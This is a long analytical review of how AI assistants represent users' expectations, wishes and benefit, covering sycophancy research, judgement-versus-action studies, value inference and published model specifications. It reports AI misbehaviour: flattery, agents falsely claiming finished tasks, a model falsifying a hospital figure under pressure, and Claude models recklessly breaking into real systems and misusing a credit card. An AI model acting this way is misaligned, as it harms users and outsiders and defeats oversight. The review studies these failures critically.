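None of these experiments asked a model to predict how likely a user thinks an assistant is to carry out a task in each of several ways. Researchers could test this by having users divide 100 points among several strategies, according to how likely they think each is, before the assistant starts work. The assistant would then predict how each user divided the points. Its predictions would need to be more accurate than guessing the average division for every user, because otherwise it might only be predicting what people usually expect,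 rather than what a particular user expects.

### What models assume users want

Assistants also guess what kind of answer a user is hoping for and respond to that guess, which may help explain sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) broadly defines sycophancy as agreeing with users even when the agreement isn't warranted. A model may accept a wrong date because the user seemed sure of it. In social sycophancy, it affirms users' actions, for example by telling someone who walked out of a friend's wedding that they did nothing wrong.

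Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, suspected that models do this because they overestimate how often users want reassurance. They used two methods to get models to state their assumptions. In the first, a model gave the three descriptions of the user it considered most likely, with a probability for each. When a user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 that the user was annoyed at the restrictions, 0.3 that they wanted reassurance despite suspecting they were in the wrong, and 0.2 that they resented rules. In the second, the model scored nine assumptions from 0 to 1, including that the user wants validation, that the user wants information, and that the user is right.

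The researchers applied the first method to 500 messages from each of six collections. In the three collections about personal dilemmas, "seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase and appeared in 12–16% of responses. For posts by people who asked whether they had behaved badly, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's responses and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For ordinary chatbot conversations, the most frequent phrases concerned creative writing, so the models did not predict validation-seeking as a general habit. People also found many of the guesses reasonable. Annotators picked the best of three GPT-4o descriptions of a user and rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average.

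Cheng and colleagues also applied the second method to eight very long conversations in which six people had developed delusions and suffered severe psychological harm. Assumptions that the user wanted support or company scored higher than assumptions that the user wanted information or practical help. As the conversations went on, the assumptions linked to sycophancy grew stronger with GPT-4o and Gemini but weaker with a Llama model, perhaps because that model handles long texts less well.

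To find out whether such assumptions affect replies, the researchers trained probes to predict the scores from the hidden states of two Llama models, then steered the models along the probes' directions. Steering towards assumptions such as "the user wants validation" made replies more validating and more evasive. Steering towards the assumption that the user wants information or practical help made replies less validating and slightly more likely to challenge the user's account. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, steering towards the assumption that the user wants objectivity made replies more evasive. Steering had little effect on factual sycophancy or on false beliefs about cancer, possibly because changing a model's assumptions about the user doesn't give it medical knowledge it lacks.

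Steering along directions learned from sycophancy itself also worked, but it cut an automatic score of reply quality by more than half in the worst case, compared with about 10% for the assumption directions. This is some evidence that the assumptions contribute to sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the directions may reflect features of the language that merely accompany an assumption, a problem that affects most steering experiments.

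Cheng and colleagues attribute the assumptions to a difference between what people expect of AI and what they expect of one another. They say models learn from conversations between people and don't adjust for the fact that they are machines. One group of participants imagined putting a question to an AI system and chose the kind of support they would mainly expect. Another group judged what kind the asker was mainly seeking from other people. For posts about possible bad behaviour, 54% in the first group chose reassurance or emotional support, compared with 68% in the second. For statements written to hint at a wish for validation, 58% and 94% did. The models' average scores for validation-seeking were above 0.72 for both the posts and the statements.

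This gap is real but easy to overstate. More than half the participants still expected mainly comfort or reassurance from an AI, so a model will often be right to assume this. The two groups also answered different questions. Someone may badly want comfort but expect only information because they doubt a machine can comfort anyone. In a second task, where the questions were worded more alike, annotators again thought people wanted more information and practical help from an AI. However, no experiment tested whether the assumptions come from conversations between people, and training that rewards flattery could have the same effect.

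Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used both methods on Qwen3-32B and on copies of it trained on invented documents about AI users. Each copy's documents described users as mostly helping others, exploiting others, pursuing their own legitimate goals or just completing tasks. The original model mentioned a wish for validation or reassurance for 27% of 300 requests for advice, and the retrained copies did so for 10–17%. In four of the five versions, the model's stated assumptions predicted how validating its reply would be, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.35. Cheng and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.62 between similar measures.

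The link disappeared in the copy trained on exploitative users (−0.02). Its replies were the least sycophantic, and how validating they were depended instead on whether it inferred that the user was right. It also inferred bad intent in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other versions. So a guess that someone wants validation doesn't always lead a model to provide it. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson did not repeat the human ratings of the assumptions or the analysis of their topics, so the evidence that the guesses seem reasonable to people still comes from one study.

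How much sycophancy a study finds depends on the test it uses. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a test of agreement with factual claims but the least on ELEPHANT, the test of social sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues adapted. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that ELEPHANT can count ordinary kindness as a failure. A model might therefore seem less sycophantic on ELEPHANT after steering partly because it had become colder.

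Pulipaka and colleagues scored sycophancy and response to the user's feelings separately in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for a favourable answer. Eight models from 2026 were sycophantic in 26–64% of these conversations. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower. Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced the rate from 27% to 3% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64% to 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Gemini then failed to respond properly to the user's feelings in 42% of the conversations designed to test this, up from 5.5%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth cut sycophancy by about half or more in four models without making them colder, though the researchers had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules. This suggests that a model can recognise that someone wants comfort and offer it without telling them they were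 right.

### When expectations are a poor guide

A user's expectations can be too low. Someone used to bad booking services may predict that the assistant will add a fee and share her phone number. Doing both would hardly surprise her, so both would pass the 3-bit rule. Gabriel and colleagues' other conditions still count against these actions, because the fee doesn't benefit her and she never asked the assistant to share her number. Low expectations also shouldn't stop the assistant from doing better than she predicts. If she expects a table by the door and the assistant finds one by the window at the same price, it can book that one and tell her afterwards.

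Expectations can also rest on false beliefs. A user who thinks that restaurants never charge for cancelling might expect the assistant to hold two tables until Friday. Holding both could cost her a deposit, but booking only one without telling her could leave her without the choice she was counting on. The assistant should correct her belief, then ask what she wants.

The hardest case is an expectation that the assistant has itself created. Suppose the user's probability of 0.05 for a cancelled appointment is like having seen one cancellation in 20 bookings, and she counts each new cancellation in the same way. After n bookings in a row that each involve a cancellation, her probability is

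P = (1 + n) / (20 + n).

After two such cancellations, her predicted probability that the assistant will cancel without asking is 3/22, or about 0.14, and the surprise has fallen to 2.9 bits. The assistant would then cancel a third appointment without asking, even if she had complained about the first two. She now considers this behaviour more likely, but she is still entitled to expect the assistant to ask first.

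Users' expectations change with experience. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% among people who had used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. For many of them, the change probably reflects justified trust and a better understanding of what the agent does, though a rise in automatic approval could also come from resignation.

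An assistant could guard against this by recording both what the user predicts and what she has agreed to, and checking with her whenever an action is missing from either record. After two cancellations that she objected to, she would be more likely to predict a third, but it still wouldn't be permissible.

Sycophancy creates a similar problem, because a user whose assistant always agrees with her will come to expect agreement. An assistant that aimed only to avoid surprising her would then have a reason to keep flattering her. This may also affect her dealings with other people, since *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that such AI changes how those dealings feel over time. An honest assistant will sometimes have to surprise her. It can soften the surprise by first asking whether she wants a frank opinion. But if she is about to send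 an angry email to her employer, it should tell her it thinks this is a mistake, even if she expected praise.

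## How gaps in representation turn into harm

An assistant that books an upstairs restaurant for a user in a wheelchair may have no concept of what is good for her, a concept too coarse to cover access, or an adequate concept that it doesn't use. It may also misapply an adequate concept, for example by mistaking a photo of the ramp next door for one of the restaurant's entrance. These four gaps tend to harm different people and need different fixes.

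| Gap | Typical harm | Who mainly bears it | How to detect it | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | Unpredictable mistakes on unfamiliar requests | Anyone whose case differs from common patterns of text | Vary the cases, and look for the concept in the hidden states | Training tasks that require the distinction |
| Concept too coarse | The same mistake every time | Users with unusual needs | Compare results between groups of users, not just the average | Finer distinctions in training, and more information about the user |
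| Concept misapplied | A serious mistake made with confidence | Whoever is involved in the misread situation, including outsiders | Correct the misreading and see whether the conduct changes | Better evidence, and checks before irreversible actions |
| Concept represented but not used | Harm that the assistant could have described in advance | Whoever's interests conflict with finishing the task | Compare its judgement as an observer with its conduct as an agent | Changes to what training rewards, and limits on acting without approval |

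An assistant that has only misapplied a concept should act differently once someone corrects its mistake, so a tester can use a correction to find out what went wrong with the booking. She first asks the assistant whether a restaurant with stairs suits this user. If it says no and explains why, the concept is neither absent nor too coarse, at least for answering questions. She then tells it that this restaurant has stairs. If it cancels the booking, it had misread the situation, but if it keeps the booking, it represents the concept without using it to decide what to do.

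Better concepts may prevent only a small share of the harm. Suppose an assistant has an adequate concept in 98% of cases, applies it correctly in 95% of those, and acts on it in 90% of those. It gets about 84% of cases right (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90). If it had an adequate concept in every case, that would rise to about 86%. If it instead always acted on the concepts it applied correctly, it would get about 93% right.

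### Judging one way and choosing another

Several studies have looked for a gap between what models judge and what they choose. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the values models claim with the values their advice expresses. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible actions, each expressing one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence. This gave 15,000 questions with four options each. In one, a separated parent is upset that their three-year-old is about to meet the father's new girlfriend, and the options include insisting on being consulted in future and proposing a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed. Ten models and 47 people chose among such options and filled in a standard questionnaire about their values.

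The questionnaire answers predicted the choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Yet four of the models could identify which option expressed a given value 89% of the time, close to the 91% that two experts achieved on a sample.

When the researchers asked these four models to answer as someone who strongly held the value, accuracy fell, by as much as 6.6% for one model on one value. Huang and colleagues call this role-play resistance. But part of the drop may not be a failure, because a person who strongly values security also cares about other things and might reasonably choose another option.

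*Knowing But Not Doing* measured "doing" by which advice a model chose from a list. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used a similarly limited measure and got a different result. It described someone who witnesses a crime, varying the seriousness of the crime and the witness's closeness to the culprit, from stranger to family member. It then asked six models whether reporting the crime is right, whether people report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?" Each question had 432 prompts.

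On average, the models answered more than 90% of the time that reporting the crime is right, and that they would report it. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the culprit was a friend or relative. So the models represented the pull of loyalty, but their own stated decisions hardly reflected it. The study treats this gap as a possible source of misalignment. That seems hasty, because predicting that people will shield a brother who has beaten somebody up is not a reason to think they should. It is also unclear how accurate the predictions were. Four annotators checked 80 of the cases, but they judged whether each crime should be reported, not whether people would report it.

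The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues compared general self-descriptions with particular choices, whereas the study of witnesses compared judgements and choices about the same case. Neither is strong evidence of how a model would act, since a model that answers "yes" to "Do you report it?" has no means of making the report, no brother who would be affected and no unfinished task that a report would disrupt.

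*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) added an incentive to act wrongly. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital that will receive a bonus if its average emergency wait is under 30 minutes. The true average is 38 minutes, and the bonus would save three jobs, including Dana's. The small open model OLMo-3-7B judged as an observer that Dana should enter the true figure, but when asked to act as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

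In 19% of the scenarios where the pressure had some effect on it, OLMo-3 usually took an action it had judged wrong. The rate was 10% on versions without the pressure and 58% when a system prompt ordered the wrong action. On scenarios that allowed a direct comparison, the pressure added about 10 percentage points (interval 0 to 19). On a more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities the model gave each option, the increase was 5 points (interval 2 to 9). Some of the gap between judgement and action that remained without pressure probably arose because the model could reason before judging but had to act immediately, by giving a single letter.

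Two models built on the same Llama 3.1 weights provide the most informative comparison. Meta's fine-tuned version showed the gap, but the test detected none in Tulu 3, which another developer fine-tuned. Both learnt whatever moral concepts they have from the same text, so a concept missing from that text can't explain the difference. Letting the models reason about the stakes before acting brought their choices closer to their judgements, but it also moved them towards obeying a written rule when doing so would harm someone who wasn't present. Reasoning before acting may therefore make an assistant more obedient rather than more considerate.

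These choices are still answers to multiple-choice questions that point out the moral issue, which an agent at work would have to notice by itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-week experiment in which twenty AI researchers worked with agents and tried to make them fail. Several agents reported that they had finished tasks when they hadn't. The survey relates this to a wider pattern in which agents misrepresent whom they serve, what other people know and what their own actions have achieved. If an assistant falsely reports that it has booked a table, the user is worse off than if it had admitted failure, because she won't look for another one. Stated choices can show that a model has a concept, and sometimes that pressure overrides it, but they don't show how often pressure will override it in real tasks.

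### A simulation that was real

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find hidden information on a practice target. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake left them connected to the internet. In July Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly referred to their surroundings as simulated. After more tests, it concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

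In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic gave separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the evidence as part of a simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the evidence was real.

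These figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic asked the copies a direct question, while the original model had to raise it unprompted. The original had also received an assurance that it had no internet access, which was a good reason to doubt the first signs of reality. But the assurance can't justify doubt indefinitely. Suppose the model began 99% sure that everything was simulated, and each sign was four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After five independent signs, the odds of reality would be

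(1 / 99) × 4⁵ ≈ 10.3 to 1,

or about 91%. The actual signs weren't independent, since someone who imitates one website well will probably imitate others well too. Even so, a careful agent would at some point have tested the assumption, and Mythos 5 never did so systematically after reaching the internet.

A misapplied concept does not seem to fully explain the incident. The model could distinguish real systems from simulated ones but appears to have misclassified these. If that were the whole explanation, correcting the mistake should have changed what the model did. Anthropic tested this by replaying the incident from the moment before the model committed itself to the harmful plan, with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed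 at about 45%.

Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software as planned, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do so. The difference between real and simulated therefore did affect its conduct, but only when no doubt remained. This is close to the ordinary meaning of recklessness, which is going ahead despite a known risk of serious harm. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% or less when asked why it was continuing. If breaking into a real company is 1,000 times as bad as failing an exercise, even a 1% risk makes the expected harm of continuing ten times the harm of failing, so the model should have stopped on its own estimate.

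Recklessness therefore explains this incident better than a missing concept does, and of the four gaps, "represented but not used" fits best. The misreading may even have resulted from the drive to finish. When asked during the incident whether its actions might affect real systems, the model said they might in up to 88% of answers soon after settling on its plan, but in only about 15% some 200 actions later. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. Its tools for reading hidden states found weak signs of unexpressed doubts, but the company considers this evidence inconclusive.

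Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly described its target as a real company, but took the company to be part of the exercise because it could reach the site and the name nearly matched the fictional one. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. When Anthropic added a notice saying that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model touched the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and almost all the remaining contact was reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the share to zero. These results are consistent with the model having a concept of permission but misapplying it. But the model was also careless, since it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission, the model always conceded that nobody had, although the question was somewhat leading.

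Pressure to finish had a large effect on a third model, which Anthropic uses internally for research. It had lost access to its practice target and went looking for it on other organisations' machines. In replays where the instructions let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within a few steps of losing the target. Reminders also worked, but their effect faded quickly. A message restating the limits of the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, and in 40% if it came three steps earlier. A booking assistant could similarly fail to account for a user's wheelchair if the user mentioned it at the start of a long task.

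Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it identified a decision it regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and earned a reward only by accepting failure. The other trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it. Designers of everyday assistants face the same temptation, because an assistant that seldom stops to ask is pleasant to use as long as it guesses correctly.

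In simulated versions of the exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. But it also occurred without a faulty set-up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

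Milder cases also occurred in training, on more familiar tasks. Mythos 5 once had to buy a ticket and found only a colleague's credit card. It noted that using the card might be financial misuse, then used it, reasoning that the setting was a sandbox. Nobody lost money because the setting was artificial. But acting on that reasoning is dangerous when an assistant can't always tell a simulated purchase from a real one.

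### The same mistake for the same people

A single use of a coarse concept usually does less harm than a reckless action can, but an assistant with millions of users repeats the mistake. Suppose a million people each book 50 dinners a year, and 2% of them use wheelchairs. If human advisers made mistakes at random in 2% of bookings, there would be a million bad dinners, or about one per person. An assistant that ignored access and always sent wheelchair users to restaurants with stairs they couldn't climb would also cause a million bad dinners, but the 20,000 wheelchair users would have all of them.

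The average success rate is 98% in both cases, so a developer who looks only at the average can't tell them apart. Adding more users won't even out the mistakes, because each additional wheelchair user gets the same bad advice. Advice that ignores a user's circumstances follows this pattern when it suits most people but endangers a few.

Shared mistakes also make second opinions less useful. If three human advisers each overlook a problem 30% of the time, independently of one another, all three overlook it in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of cases. If the user asks three assistants that share one model and one blind spot, the figure stays near 30%. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan described the general worry, called algorithmic monoculture, for institutions that all use the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) adds that a shared rule can look like the best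 choice to each institution and still leave society worse off than a mixture of noisier judges. It also cites work by Bommasani and colleagues on the extent to which systems built from shared components reject the same people. If one system wrongly rejects someone, every other system may do the same.

Switching to a different company's model may not help much. The ten models that Huang and colleagues tested came from American and Chinese developers, yet the correlation between any two models' overall value choices was at least 0.99, compared with −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs of people. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions, while each person answered about 107, so part of this contrast is due to chance, which made people look more different than they are. The figures also describe only how often each model favoured each value overall, so two models could have matching figures and still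 fail different users.

Assistants sometimes agree because they are right, as when they all steer a coeliac user away from the noodle bar. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measure of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. For assistants, the most useful comparison would count how often different models fail the same person, looking only at users for whom the popular choice is wrong. A developer who finds a shared mistake can correct it for everyone at once, but the mistake affects few people, and their complaints are easy to miss among many satisfied users.

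### When a good user model does harm

A more detailed picture of each user could make an assistant's concepts less coarse, but it can also be used against the user. Suppose an assistant has worked out that its user is lonely after a divorce and spends freely late at night. With the same understanding of her, it could suggest dinner with a friend she has been meaning to see, or wait until midnight and offer her an expensive tasting menu on which the assistant's owner earns a commission.

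A cruder user model would lead the commission-seeking assistant to push tasting menus at everybody, annoying many people but exploiting fewer. It would lead the helpful assistant to send her to a crowded bar full of couples. More detail makes the first assistant worse for her and the second one better. The harm therefore comes from the goal, and the detail makes it larger, as in Gabriel and colleagues' pandemic example.

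The three concepts aren't equally useful for manipulation. An assistant that adds a hidden £2 fee needs to predict what the user expects, so that it can choose a fee she won't notice. It also needs to represent what she asked for, so that it can appear to comply. It hardly needs to represent what is good for her. A developer worried about manipulation therefore has little reason to withhold the concept of benefit, and more reason to watch how an assistant uses its estimates of what the user believes. The developer can't remove those estimates, because an honest assistant needs them too.

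This doesn't make detailed user models harmless, because developers can't be certain of an assistant's goals. Let p be the probability that the assistant's goal is bad for the user, G what she gains from a finer model if the goal is good, and B what she loses if it is bad. The finer model is worth having only if

(1 − p)G > pB.

If she stands to lose nine times as much as she could gain, p must be below 10%. The possible loss is usually small for restaurant bookings, but an assistant that handles someone's savings, or talks to them every night about their marriage, needs stronger evidence of good goals before it gets a detailed picture of them. Whatever the assistant's goals, a thief or a later owner of the company could also exploit the stored facts. That risk is a reason to store less about the user, but not to prefer an assistant that doesn't understand, in general, why lonely people might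 spend too much.

Paternalism is harder to classify, because a paternalistic assistant does aim at the user's good. Suppose the user asks for a table at an expensive restaurant, and the assistant, which can see her bank balance, books a cheaper one without telling her. It may have wrongly assumed that she had forgotten about the rent, or it may have understood her and given her decision no weight. A tester could tell the assistant that she has checked her balance and chosen this restaurant for her mother's seventieth birthday. If the assistant then books the restaurant she chose, its mistake was misreading what she wanted, which a better user model would have prevented. If it still books the cheaper one, the fault lies in its goal, and a better user model would only help it find more persuasive reasons to overrule her.

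## Specifying values when the assistant's concepts may differ from ours

Suppose the developer of the assistant that booked the cheaper restaurant adds the instruction "Always act for the user's benefit." This may not change the assistant's behavior, because if it takes benefit to mean prudent spending, it was already acting as instructed when it overruled the user. A system can follow an instruction to benefit someone only according to its own concept of benefit. Rewards have a similar limit, because a system can learn to pursue only what it can distinguish.

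Value specification means stating or training in what an AI system should aim at and respect. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that it has to begin with concept alignment, which means getting AI systems to understand the world in terms of the concepts people use. They give the example of a young child who watches someone pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The child thinks the tall glass contains more juice because the child doesn't yet have the concept of volume. An adult and this child could agree that everyone should get the same amount and still disagree about whether the two glasses are a fair split.

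An assistant may use the same words as us without sharing our concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part", and pointing at more rabbits won't settle which. An assistant might likewise use "good for the user" to mean "what the user will approve of", and most restaurant bookings wouldn't reveal the difference because they would fit both meanings. Quine's argument shows that fluent use of our words is weak evidence of shared concepts. It doesn't show that an assistant's concepts differ from ours, since it also applies to people, who mostly manage to understand one another.

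### Inferring values from behaviour

Developers could avoid defining benefit by having a system work out what people value from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R).

Here R is a possible reward function, a score for how much the person values each outcome, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The method can carry over to new situations. For example, a system that infers from someone's meals at home that they dislike spinach can predict that they will avoid it in a restaurant.

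To work out how likely the behaviour is under a given R, the system has to assume something about how the person sees the situation. Standard methods assume that the person knows how everything works and chooses more or less optimally. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when this assumption is wrong. In its example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a family bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by going through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes that she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers the fast-food place.

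Some invented numbers show how the error arises. Suppose the observer sees Alice get coffee three times. Once she starts where she can reach the bakery by the street, and she goes to the bakery. The other two times she would have to cut through the building to reach it, and she goes to the fast-food place. Assume that when both places seem reachable, she has a 90% chance of picking the one she prefers. The table gives the probability of this behaviour in each case.

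| | Prefers the bakery | Prefers fast food |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the building is unlocked | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Doesn't know | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

A standard observer uses only the top row. If both preferences seemed equally likely beforehand, this observer is 90% sure that Alice prefers fast food. Another observer thinks Alice is equally likely to know about the door or not, so they add up each column, getting 0.909 for the bakery and 0.181 for fast food. This observer is 83% sure that Alice prefers the bakery.

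The second observer uses the remedy that Rane and colleagues propose, which is to infer the person's values and their picture of the situation together:

P(R, C | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, C) × P(R, C),

where C is the person's construal, the simplified picture they plan with. The researchers tested this on three small grid maps, in which simulated people walked to a pink or a yellow goal around blue blocks. Some blocks had notches that a person could walk through, but only some people noticed them. One simulated person preferred the pink goal but ignored the notches, and so reached it on only one map. The standard method confidently inferred a preference for yellow, whereas joint inference got the preference right. When the simulated people understood the notches, the two methods did about equally well.

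Rane and colleagues also showed the same routes to 100 people and asked them which goal each walker preferred and whether the walker had realised that the notches were passable. In three of the four scenarios, 98–99% of participants got the preference right. In the hard scenario, where the walker preferred pink but ignored the notches, 70% did. Joint inference matched people's answers more closely than the standard method did (a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.76), but each figure rests on only four scenarios. The instructions had told participants that walkers might overlook the notches. So people can evidently reason about someone else's concepts when prompted, but the experiment doesn't show how often they do so unprompted.

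Alice arguably lacks a fact rather than a concept, since she knows what a door is. Another of the paper's examples is closer to a missing concept. A pedestrian who doesn't distinguish the bike lane from the pavement may stand in the lane, and an observer who ignores this gap in their understanding might infer that they want a bicycle to hit them. In both examples the observer understands the situation better than the person does, and wrongly assumes that the person shares that understanding. An assistant could make the same mistake with a wheelchair user who always books the same hotel restaurant because she doesn't know that three places nearby have step-free side entrances. An assistant that has seen the floor plans might infer that she prefers the hotel's food.

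Joint inference is harder outside a grid. The simulated system had to consider only two construals, and the researchers supplied both. They acknowledge that real situations have countless features a person might overlook. Behaviour can also be uninformative. If the observer had seen only the two trips on which Alice went to the fast-food place, the standard method would assign a 99% probability to her preferring it, and joint inference would assign 64%. The lower estimate still favours the wrong answer, but it is uncertain enough to give an assistant a good reason to ask.

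### Training on a proxy

Developers of assistants rely more on rewards than on inferring values from behaviour. Because they can't measure benefit directly, they reward a proxy, such as a rating. This can lead to specification gaming, in which an assistant exploits loopholes in its objective. For example, an assistant rewarded for each confirmed booking can get more reward by confirming four tables for the same evening. The reward itself is at fault here, because it reinforces the wrong behaviour even during training.

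In goal misgeneralisation, the reward may be correct in every training case, but the system learns a different goal that earns the same reward in those cases. For the restaurant-booking scheduler that Gabriel and colleagues imagined, "book a restaurant" and "arrange the meeting as the user would want" earned the same reward throughout training. No number of additional meetings of this kind could have taught the scheduler which goal its developers intended. The two goals first required different actions when the pandemic began.

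The remedies also differ. For the assistant that confirms four tables, the developer has to change the reward. For the scheduler, the developer has to think in advance of cases in which the user doesn't want a restaurant and add them to the training data. Neither failure implies that the system lacks the concept of benefit.

A well-known case of training on a poor proxy is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users found that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. On 2 May, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several changes had each looked helpful, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

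Invented scores show how such a change can tip the balance. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 8 and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings have weight w, then

frank reply = 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering reply = 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w.

The frank reply scores higher at a weight of 0.2, by 7.4 to 6.6, but the flattering one scores higher at 0.4, by 7.2 to 6.8. The preferred reply changes at a weight of one third, although nobody has decided that flattery is good for people.

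OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because, like the new reward, it relied on users' reactions. To discover that a proxy no longer tracks benefit to users, a developer needs a measure that doesn't share the proxy's faults, such as how users are doing some weeks later.

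The episode is closer to specification gaming than to goal misgeneralisation, because the ratings rewarded agreement during training. It provides little evidence about whether GPT-4o had a concept of benefit. Pulipaka and colleagues found that sycophancy in newer models falls sharply when they are prompted to put accuracy first, so those models at least can often tell a pleasing answer from an accurate one.

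### Naming the concept in words

If a model has already learnt a concept from text, developers can refer to it by name instead of rewarding a proxy for it, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do in long published documents. Anthropic uses its document in training, so the words help to shape the training signal rather than replace it. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, for example, the reward depends on the rating model's understanding of a word such as "wellbeing". That understanding is still a proxy, though it may well be a better one than a thumbs-up.

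*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic wants its Claude models to attend to when they help someone. A model should consider what the user is asking for, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", and the goal behind the request. It should also consider standards the user would take for granted, such as not switching to another programming language halfway through. It should respect the user's right to make decisions about their own life. If it disagrees with how the user wants something done, it can voice its concerns but should then do it the user's way. It should also give appropriate weight to the user's long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic.

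These points cover much the same ground as benefit, asking and expectation, but the constitution defines neither flourishing nor appropriate weight. Anthropic leaves both to the model's understanding, with some guidance. It wants Claude to draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life, such as the general view that flattery and fostering isolation are harmful, moralising is disrespectful, and honesty and support for someone's growth show real care. Claude should accept a user's reliance on it if the user would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills may not endorse relying on Claude to write it for them.

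Anthropic chose this approach deliberately. Askell and colleagues accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and they keep a few for cases where mistakes would be very serious. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and training on them may teach the model more than intended. For example, Claude could be trained always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person. Askell and colleagues worry that Claude would then learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. If they are right, a crude rule meant to make a model benefit people could damage its concept of benefit.

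In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge well when their instructions don't cover a situation. It has reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI treats faithfulness to intent as the foundation. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A new subsection covers how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to work out what someone wants.

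OpenAI starts from what the person intends, while Anthropic starts from the character of an assistant that cares about the person. In ordinary cases the results are probably similar. Under either company's document, an assistant asked to book a steakhouse for a user with a heart condition should probably mention the menu, then book the table if she still wants it. The documents depend more on a model's concepts when respect for a choice conflicts with concern for the person, because neither company gives a formula for weighing them.

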